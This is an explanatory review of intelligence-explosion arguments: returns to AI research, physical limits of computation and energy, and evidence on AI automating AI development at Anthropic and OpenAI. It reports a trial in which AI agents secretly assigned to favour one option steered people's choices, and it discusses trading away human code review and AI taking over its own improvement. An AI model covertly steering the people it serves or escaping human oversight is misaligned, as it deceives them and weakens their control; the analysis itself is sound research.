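Better judgement could help by reducing the number of failed experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates this with programs that choose which idea to test next. A program that deliberately picks the best available idea 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. Even a program that always picked the best idea needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. The limit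 follows partly from the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of test. A clever researcher might also design a test that needs fewer resources, which is what those who expect small experiments to suffice have in mind.

### Software, AI technology and the full stack

Even if fixed hardware stops a software explosion, AI could still help produce more and better hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three cases by how much of its own production process AI has to improve before progress becomes very fast.

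| Type of explosion | What AI has to improve | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and the design of chips | Many months to adapt factories and produce the new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% |

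These probabilities are the three researchers' own judgements. They assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that regulation, war and similar human obstacles do not interfere.

The chances rise down the table because the returns improve. Doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though the figure for intellectual work alone would be lower. In chip production, if robots can build every part of a factory, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots would then push the return above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

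Diminishing returns to software are therefore a much weaker argument against intelligence explosions in general than against a software explosion. But the hardware loops are slower because they require mines, power supplies and factories, so a full-stack explosion would probably give people more time to notice and respond.

### Chalmers, Thorstad and Yudkowsky

Philosophers have debated diminishing returns without estimating r. Chalmers, whose paper on the singularity first appeared in 2010, argued that Good's loop would eventually produce a system as far beyond the best human mind as that mind is beyond a mouse's. His argument relies on what he called the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a version from Chalmers's 2012 reply to critics, in which an increase in one system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of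 the systems it can design.

Chalmers responded to the objection that returns might diminish by arguing that small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people can design. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average person's, but he helped to invent the computer.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained rapid growth in intelligence is extraordinary and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He does not claim that an explosion is impossible. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources are limited. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. In his view, the comparison with Turing shows at most that returns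 are high near the human level, not that they stay high for many generations of machines.

Yudkowsky calls the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. As in his chain-reaction comparison, the outcome depends on k, the return on each round. A k below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle". A k slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. An explosion requires a k far above 1 and short rounds.

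The argument for a fizzle resembles Thorstad's point about chess. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Suppose w units of work improve an AI system's ability by only log₂ w, and the system then adds this gain to its work. The first 1,024 units give a gain of 10. Adding that gain brings the work to 1,034 units, which raises the total gain to only 10.014, and further rounds add almost nothing.

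Yudkowsky's main evidence that diminishing returns would not stop an intelligence explosion comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each large gain in intelligence. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified. The evidence also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may differ from how hard it is for researchers to improve AI software.

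His other argument fits the research equation better. When people invented agriculture, science and computers, they could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. AI systems could do the equivalent, so their growth may be faster than human history suggests. The research equation captures this by making research effort rise with software efficiency. The argument undermines Thorstad's use of falling human research productivity, since the same data on chips imply an r of about 5. But it doesn't follow that r is above 1 for AI software.

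Thorstad's point about linear gains is also less decisive than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic, so linear gains in them can represent exponential gains in playing strength. An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better AI system completes research, which chess ratings don't measure.

Thorstad's case is stronger on how long high returns would last. Estimates of r near 1 make it plausible that progress would accelerate at first. But reaching a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice would probably take many more rounds of improvement, and no one has data on returns that far ahead. Davidson and Houlden, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, agree that returns would worsen along the way.

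### Slower progress is not a halt

Progress can continue even when returns are too weak to accelerate it. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, software efficiency grows roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 2.3. Its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but efficiency eventually passes any given level. The same is true if fixed computing power limits research effort. AI then makes progress as a fixed human workforce would, more and more slowly but without stopping.

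Software can improve dramatically even if returns are too weak to keep progress accelerating. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every three months while people do the research, and that automation initially makes progress eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so after seven doublings the pace is back to one doubling every three months. By then software is 128 times as efficient, after less than eight months instead of the 21 it would have taken at the original pace.

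Diminishing returns can halt an intelligence explosion outright only if there is a ceiling or if gains shrink so quickly that their total is finite, as in Yudkowsky's logarithmic example. The research equation has no such limit unless someone adds one.

Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling on software efficiency. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, so progress slows for the remaining five-sixths. If the ceiling were ten billion times the starting level, progress would accelerate until software was about 50 times as efficient as at the start.

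Even so, their simulations give about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes at least ten. The simulations hold hardware fixed, so the whole gain comes from software. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were more sceptical and doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten.

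## Which physical limits apply, and how far away are they?

Physical limits can restrict AI progress in two ways. Some set a ceiling that capability can never pass. Others restrict how fast capability can rise, and these can matter long before any ceiling is near. In Ord's outline of an intelligence explosion, a limit on speed ends the acceleration, and a ceiling later flattens the capability curve.

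### Six possible ceilings

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion might level off:

- **Intelligence itself:** even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, and it would lose some games from a bad enough position, as a perfect chess player who started without a queen would probably lose to a grandmaster.
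- **Intelligence per unit of resource:** even with the best possible algorithms and hardware, a mind can use only the matter and energy within its reach.
- **The hardware paradigm:** the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The algorithmic paradigm:** the best possible neural network may get less out of a computer than some other kind of program would.
- **Training data:** existing data leave out much of what people know but cannot easily put into words, and much that depends on context.
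- **Earlier stalls:** the AI system that starts the process may have limitations that stop progress before any of these ceilings.

The first two limits would apply to any technology. AI developers might get around the others by switching to a different kind of chip or algorithm, or by collecting new data. Physics gives fairly definite figures for hardware and energy, but nobody can yet measure how close an algorithm is to the best possible one.

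### The least energy a computation can use

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat only when it loses information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that this is why von Neumann was wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release a minimum amount of heat. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output always determines the input and the operation loses no information. An AND operation does lose information, because it turns two bits into one and an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

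The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, could erase about 350 million trillion bits at this minimum.

AI developers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about ten erased bits per operation. Combining two eight-bit numbers into one loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. Under that assumption, the limit is about 30 million trillion operations per joule.

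Nvidia's Rubin chip performs about 16,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second and draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. That is about 9 trillion operations per joule, so Landauer's limit is more than three million times higher.

Computers might be able to go beyond even this limit. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations, which lose no information, are enough for any computation. A chip that used them could in principle recover most of its energy instead of turning it into heat.

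Lloyd's limits apply to reversible computers too. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with average energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd calculated that an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits if all of its mass were available as energy. Dividing the energy among more processors would not raise the total, because each would run more slowly.

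Even if each Rubin operation counts as several hundred elementary steps, Lloyd's limit is more than 10^30 times the chip's speed. But Lloyd warns that no one may ever reach such limits. The laptop would hold about as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases, and its designer would need almost complete control over that energy.

### How much better can conventional chips get?

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, whose maximum energy efficiency is much lower than Landauer's limit allows. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated this maximum in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by adding up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors and charge the wires between them.

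A transistor that used only Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, so they assumed that a reliable one needs at least ten times as much energy. They allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per four-bit operation. They also assumed that the supply voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, which would save energy because the energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage.

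Combining these ranges gave a central estimate of 4,700 trillion four-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for numerical precision, this was about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, a leading AI chip at the time. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000. The paper's figure for Landauer's minimum, 4 × 10^−21 joules, omits the factor of ln 2, but this error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

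Rubin performs about 50,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, or 28 trillion per joule. Chips could therefore become about 170 times as efficient as Rubin before reaching the central estimate of the ceiling. For 16-bit operations, the specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* give a remaining factor of about 130. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of the leading chips has doubled about every two years. A 170-fold gain would take around 15 years at that rate, though anything from 10 to 20 years is plausible because the ceiling is uncertain.

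*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a talk from Sandia, an American national laboratory, is more pessimistic, putting conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their limits. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, they would reach those limits around 2030. The estimates may differ partly because Sandia's is for low-level energy efficiency, whereas Ho and colleagues also allow for designs that need fewer switches per operation. Sandia's response to the limit is to develop reversible chips, which Ho and colleagues left out because they would require a substantial redesign.

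A ceiling on one measure of performance may not limit AI. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that the current type of chip would reach at most 100 to 1,000 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Rubin already reaches 130 trillion. But it performs nearly 400 times as many operations a second on four-bit numbers, and AI systems can do much of their work with numbers this short. Developers cannot repeat this gain many times, since a number needs at least one bit.

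### The total room for progress

Forethought's note combines the limits on hardware with a guess about software. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Source of progress | Possible gain in effective compute | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About a trillion-fold | Comparison with human learning, plus a guess at how far the brain could be improved on |
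| Better chips | About 200-fold for conventional chips; a few million-fold near Landauer's limit | Energy per operation |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | About 300,000-fold | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and total energy capture 3,000-fold |
| More chips, with energy captured in space | About a further billion-fold | Solar collectors capture the Sun's whole output |

The software estimate is the least certain. It assumes that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 operations. If training the first AI system to match the best human experts takes 10^29, that training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could then improve on the brain by a further factor of between 10,000 and ten billion. They reason that people spend little of their lives in focused study, learn from material that could be better,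 and have brains that evolved within biological limits. Multiplying the two factors gives a total improvement of between a billion-fold and a million-billion-fold, with a midpoint of a trillion-fold on a logarithmic scale.

The energy figures also suggest that software accounts for most of the gap between AI and human learning. If Anyone Builds It's *won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?* puts a person's total energy use at about 100 watts. At Rubin's eight-bit efficiency, 10^24 operations would take about as much energy as a human body uses in 36 years. If human learning does take roughly 10^24 operations, current chips are already about as energy-efficient as people at learning, but current AI training needs far more operations.

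Davidson and colleagues convert these gains into steps in capability, each about the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In recent years, each step has required roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. At that rate, software could provide about four more steps, better chips about two, and a larger supply of chips between two and five. This estimate extrapolates from a few generations of models to a far wider range, and later steps might need more computing power or add less capability.

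### Energy from the Earth to the stars

People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts). The table shows how long steady growth could continue before they needed all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, or all the energy the Sun gives off.

| Energy supply | Power in terawatts | Doublings from today | Time at 3% a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight striking the Earth | 174,000 | 13 | About 300 years | 13 years |
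| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44 | About 1,000 years | 44 years |

The starting figure hardly affects the result. Starting from Ho and colleagues' figure for world energy use in 2021, equivalent to about 16 terawatts, would add only a third of a doubling. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase in energy capture on Earth corresponds to about a third of the sunlight in the first row.

The world's current energy use could support very large training runs. Ho and colleagues calculated that chips at their estimated efficiency limit could perform about 10^35 16-bit operations with a year of that energy. That is roughly ten billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip, so even free chips would have made computing only about 11 times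 cheaper.

Once a civilisation uses all of the Sun's output, it has to travel to other stars to get more energy. Nothing can travel faster than light, so after t years its outposts lie within a sphere of radius t light years, whose volume grows with the cube of t. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. Another thousand years of growth at 3% would require the output of about seven trillion Suns, all within 1,000 light years, whereas Ord puts the number of stars in the whole Galaxy at 200 billion.

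Cubic growth also slows in percentage terms. A sphere's volume doubles when its radius grows by 26%. At the speed of light, that takes 260 years after the first 1,000 years of expansion, and 2,600 years after the first 10,000. Cubic growth at this speed is also an upper limit. Real spacecraft would be slower, and because the Galaxy is a fairly flat disc, the number of stars within reach would eventually grow more slowly than the sphere's volume.

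### What limits the speed of progress?

In 2014, Bostrom described the possibility that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely, partly because a leading AI model takes about three months to train.

The theoretical speed limit may be far higher. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold in three years. Davidson and colleagues think it could conceivably double every day or so in the future, a 1,000-fold rise in ten days. As a precedent for hardware multiplying quickly, they point to fruit flies, whose numbers, and therefore brains, can double in days. They acknowledge that a fly's brain cannot run whatever software an engineer chooses, so chip factories might never copy themselves that fast.

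Today's chip factories are much slower. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. New chip factories take years to build, as do many power plants and the lines that connect them to the grid. AI might speed up construction before capable robots exist. *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI systems could direct human workers well enough for their productivity to approach or exceed that of today's best workers. People can only work so efficiently, so growth beyond that limit would depend on robots.

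Experiments are another constraint. Chip research partly depends on materials science, where researchers have to make and test physical samples. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce AI systems far better than human experts. But it questions whether even a large number of these systems could build radically new technologies within a couple of years, since a shortage of skilled workers may not be the main obstacle.

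Construction limits have not yet stopped data centres from growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This pace can't continue for long, because after ten more years, starting from one gigawatt, a single site would draw about four terawatts, a fifth of all the energy people use today.

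Companies that run AI models already face power limits. *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks* (Mitchell, July 2026) describes operators trying to produce more output without exceeding their electricity and cooling limits. The article's efficiency claims come from Nvidia, which profits when customers replace older chips, but any site with a fixed power supply faces these limits.

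A fixed power supply can still support a great deal of computing. Nvidia says that 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre can perform 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit training operations a second. At full speed, a site ten times as large could perform about 10^29 operations in three months, which is the amount that Forethought's software estimate assumes for the first AI to match top human experts. A real training run would take longer, because it would reach only part of the advertised speed and some of the work needs numbers longer than four bits.

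Those 40,000 chips also need 12 petabytes of a special fast memory, or about 300 gigabytes each. If memory makers could supply only half of that, half the chips would be unusable. In the model by Jafari and colleagues, the tightest limit among power, memory and data links determines the pace, so doubling the power supply of a data centre that is short of memory gains nothing.

The supply of computing power was still rising quickly in 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, had doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of two million H100s. Total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Such gains can partly make up for a shortage of chips or electricity,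 although they don't necessarily make training faster.

### Why distant ceilings say little about the start

The limits on energy and computation rule out infinite computing in finite time. A civilisation can reach only a finite amount of energy by any given date, and by Lloyd's formula, that energy can support only a finite number of operations per second. This holds even for reversible computers, which Landauer's limit does not cover.

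A limit on computing does not necessarily limit capability. In Jafari and colleagues' model, a fixed power supply rules out infinite capability only if the gain from each operation grows no faster than capability itself. If the gain grew with the square of capability, capability in the model would still reach infinity. But a computer with finite memory can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best. Its performance could be infinite only on a scale such as mean time between failures, which is infinite for a program that never fails.

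These ceilings have almost no effect on whether an intelligence explosion begins. In the logistic equation, a ceiling a trillion times above the present level reduces today's growth by one part in a trillion. The start depends on whether AI can do the research and whether the returns on that research are high enough.

Plenty of room for improvement doesn't make an explosion likely either. Light travels about a million times as fast as a jet airliner, but airliners are hardly faster than they were in the 1960s. The obstacles were fuel costs, noise and the difficulty of supersonic flight, all of which arise far below the speed of light. AI progress could likewise slow long before computers approach Landauer's limit.

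Over the next decade, AI is more likely to be held back by the time needed for training and experiments and by the supply of chips, memory and power than by any ultimate limit. The ceiling for conventional chips could also matter, particularly if Sandia's estimate is right. A shortage of new factories or power plants could not by itself prevent a software explosion, which would run on existing hardware, but it could limit how far AI gets. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000, then slows. Significantly superhuman AI would arrive only after industry had built many more and better chips, even though computers would still be far below every fundamental physical limit.

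## Do measurements show AI research speeding itself up?

AI capability can rise very quickly without AI causing any of the acceleration, because companies are also hiring more researchers and buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grow two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. With that much growth in staff and chips, the industry should make rapid progress even if AI doesn't speed up the research.

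Evidence of an intelligence explosion would have to show that the growth rate is rising, that AI labour is the cause, and that the rise lasts through several generations of AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues call progress "self-sustaining acceleration" if it would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips. No company has held those inputs fixed, so researchers have to infer what would happen from data in which everything grows at once.

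The same facts can be interpreted in very different ways. The report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

### Capability trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was similar, at about 16 points a year.

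A steady rise on this index still means exponential growth in the inputs behind it. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues use link a tenfold increase in training compute to a gain of about 15 points. They also cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index's actual rise. The trend can therefore be explained without any extra speedup from AI doing research, although data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

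The timing also counts against AI labour as the cause of the 2024 speed-up. At Anthropic, AI systems still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025, months after the index had begun to rise faster. By May 2026 their share was over 80%, yet the index was rising at about the same yearly rate. AI labour may still have contributed, because if ideas were getting harder to find, it might have kept progress from slowing.

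METR's time horizons show a similar break. In its January 2026 table, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Two months later, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months, so the doubling time has not clearly kept shrinking.

METR then reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is about the most that METR's tasks can measure. The horizon may have grown much further since, or hardly at all.

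### What the companies report

Public benchmarks measure what AI systems can do. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, they cannot show how much those systems speed up AI development, and evidence of this has to come from inside AI companies. The companies report nearly all of it themselves, and each chooses its own measures.

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes, which had passed 90% by November 2026. The company's R&D Automation Index covers a wider range of work, grading research and engineering tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, called "AI collaborates", AI agents do large pieces of work under close human direction, while at AL4 AI leads and people supervise at a high level.

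*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the results. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the categories Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the index.

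The levels may also understate AI's influence on the work that people still direct, because a researcher can formally make a decision while mostly approving what an agent proposed. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people used AI agents that had been secretly assigned to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

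Spending on AI agents has risen even faster. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily AI spending rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures show that AI now does a large part of the work, but they provide little evidence about whether research is accelerating. Agent workdays and dollars are inputs, and a company can double them without doubling its discoveries. Shares of code or work cannot exceed 100%. Two more doublings would take Anthropic's 26% past that limit, so the index has to level off soon, however fast research progresses.

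A direct measure of acceleration is how fast the models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration, but this may have changed. In an assessment published in November and cited by Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that internal AI systems were likely contributing. Anthropic has also announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

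METR's finding is the strongest evidence so far that AI research is speeding up, partly because an outside group made the assessment, but it covers only one company and one kind of task. The phrase "likely contributing" also does not specify how much of the doubling came from AI labour and how much from additional chips and staff.

### From more code to finished research

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If METR is right, the pace of model improvement had only about doubled by the autumn. The periods and measures don't match exactly, but such a gap is common in software.

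Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Part of the explanation is that writing code is only one step in producing a release. If that step takes a third of the work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes, each release takes about 21% less time and a team can produce about 27% more of them. The extra releases then compete for the same users' attention.

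The same limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies inside AI companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was generating more code. Anthropic has also reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This delay need not be permanent. Companies could remove much of it by letting AI systems review and approve more of the work, but they would have to accept less human oversight.

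Research also requires someone to judge whether a result is worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with another model on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that agents can carry out experiments without producing research that specialists accept.

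Agents do better when a task has a clear score. They have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, and an automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes the common view that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a new model could cause a burst of discoveries as it made all the improvements it was capable of finding. Progress would then slow again unless the next model could find harder ones.

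The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical for a related reason. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though the company's models kept improving on other measures. Flat results count against claims that an explosion is already under way, since the loop depends on AI systems becoming better researchers. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because an agent that almost completes a task can score the same as one that gets nowhere.

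### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop itself. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research:** the returns parameter r.
- **The research value of capability:** how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable.
- **The capability value of algorithms:** how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve.

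A self-sustaining acceleration requires a product above 1. Below 1, AI still speeds up research, but continued growth depends on more people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last quantity, which means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch's index. The product then reaches 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives a product of about 0.6, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

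A product below 1 can still raise the growth rate considerably. Their equations imply that if outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength 0.6 eventually makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would without it, and growth then continues at that rate. At a strength of 0.9 the multiplier would be 10, and at 1 or above growth never settles at a steady rate. METR's observed doubling is therefore compatible with a loop strength still below 1.

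The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort unchanged, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. An error in the estimate of research effort could have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23%.

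The 9% figure is also uncertain because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while an Anthropic document reported roughly fourfold gains. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of such gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is best read as a rough estimate, with wide error bars, that AI research is below the threshold for such an acceleration but moving towards it.

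They also describe two ways a real acceleration could remain bounded. In the first, AI systems improve quickly at narrow skills that feed back into AI research, such as optimizing algorithms, but more slowly at the broad skills that matter to the economy. A company's research could then accelerate while little changed elsewhere. METR's finding fits this possibility, since it concerns well-specified tasks.

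The second is a temporary growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total compute needed from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency does not quite double. While the gains last, the data would look like the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

### The September 2026 paper

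*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion before the evidence is conclusive. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The Greek news site InfoCom reported that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their companies.

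Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They consider this possible but do not claim that it has begun. They write that productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold", though newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

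They take the possibility seriously partly because they estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company would have enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do this work now. If the returns parameter stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

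Those conditions are hard to meet. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say they lack direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would matter. Data may limit some fields more than others. The supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. But in coding and mathematics, AI systems can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. AI research shares some of this advantage, while biology often needs slow experiments.

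The authors' recommendations don't depend on an explosion being likely. If an explosion could go from first signs to enormous change within a year or two, governments that waited for clear proof might have no time to act. This is a reasonable argument for measuring and preparing early, but it isn't evidence that an explosion is coming.

### Telling an explosion from a bounded acceleration

The Decoder summarizes three possible futures described by Anthropic: the trend stalls, efficiency gains continue while people set the direction, or AI systems take over their own improvement completely. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because the trend has not visibly flattened so far. This is weak evidence, since a trend that is still far below its limit may not have started to flatten.

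The table compares an intelligence explosion with a bounded acceleration, in which AI raises the pace of research to a new level but does not keep raising it.

| Measure | Under an explosion | Under a bounded acceleration | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The yearly gain keeps increasing | The yearly gain steps up, then holds or falls | About 14 to 16 points a year, roughly steady since 2024 |
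| METR's time horizon | Doubling times keep shrinking on new, longer tasks | Doubling times settle | About four months; the tests cannot reliably measure beyond 16 hours |
| Share of code or research done by AI | Approaches 100% | May also approach 100% | Over 90% of Anthropic's code; AI leads 26% of its research and development |
| Agent labour and spending | Rises, and each unit achieves more | Rises, but each unit achieves less | Rising steeply; output per unit unknown |
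| Pace of model improvement | Doubles repeatedly, at shorter intervals | Rises once and stays near the new level | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic, on well-specified tasks |
| Strength of the feedback loop | Above 1 and stays there | Below 1, or above it only briefly | About 0.6, very uncertain |
| Results that outside specialists accept | Increase along with agent labour | Lag well behind it | Both rejected in the two case studies |

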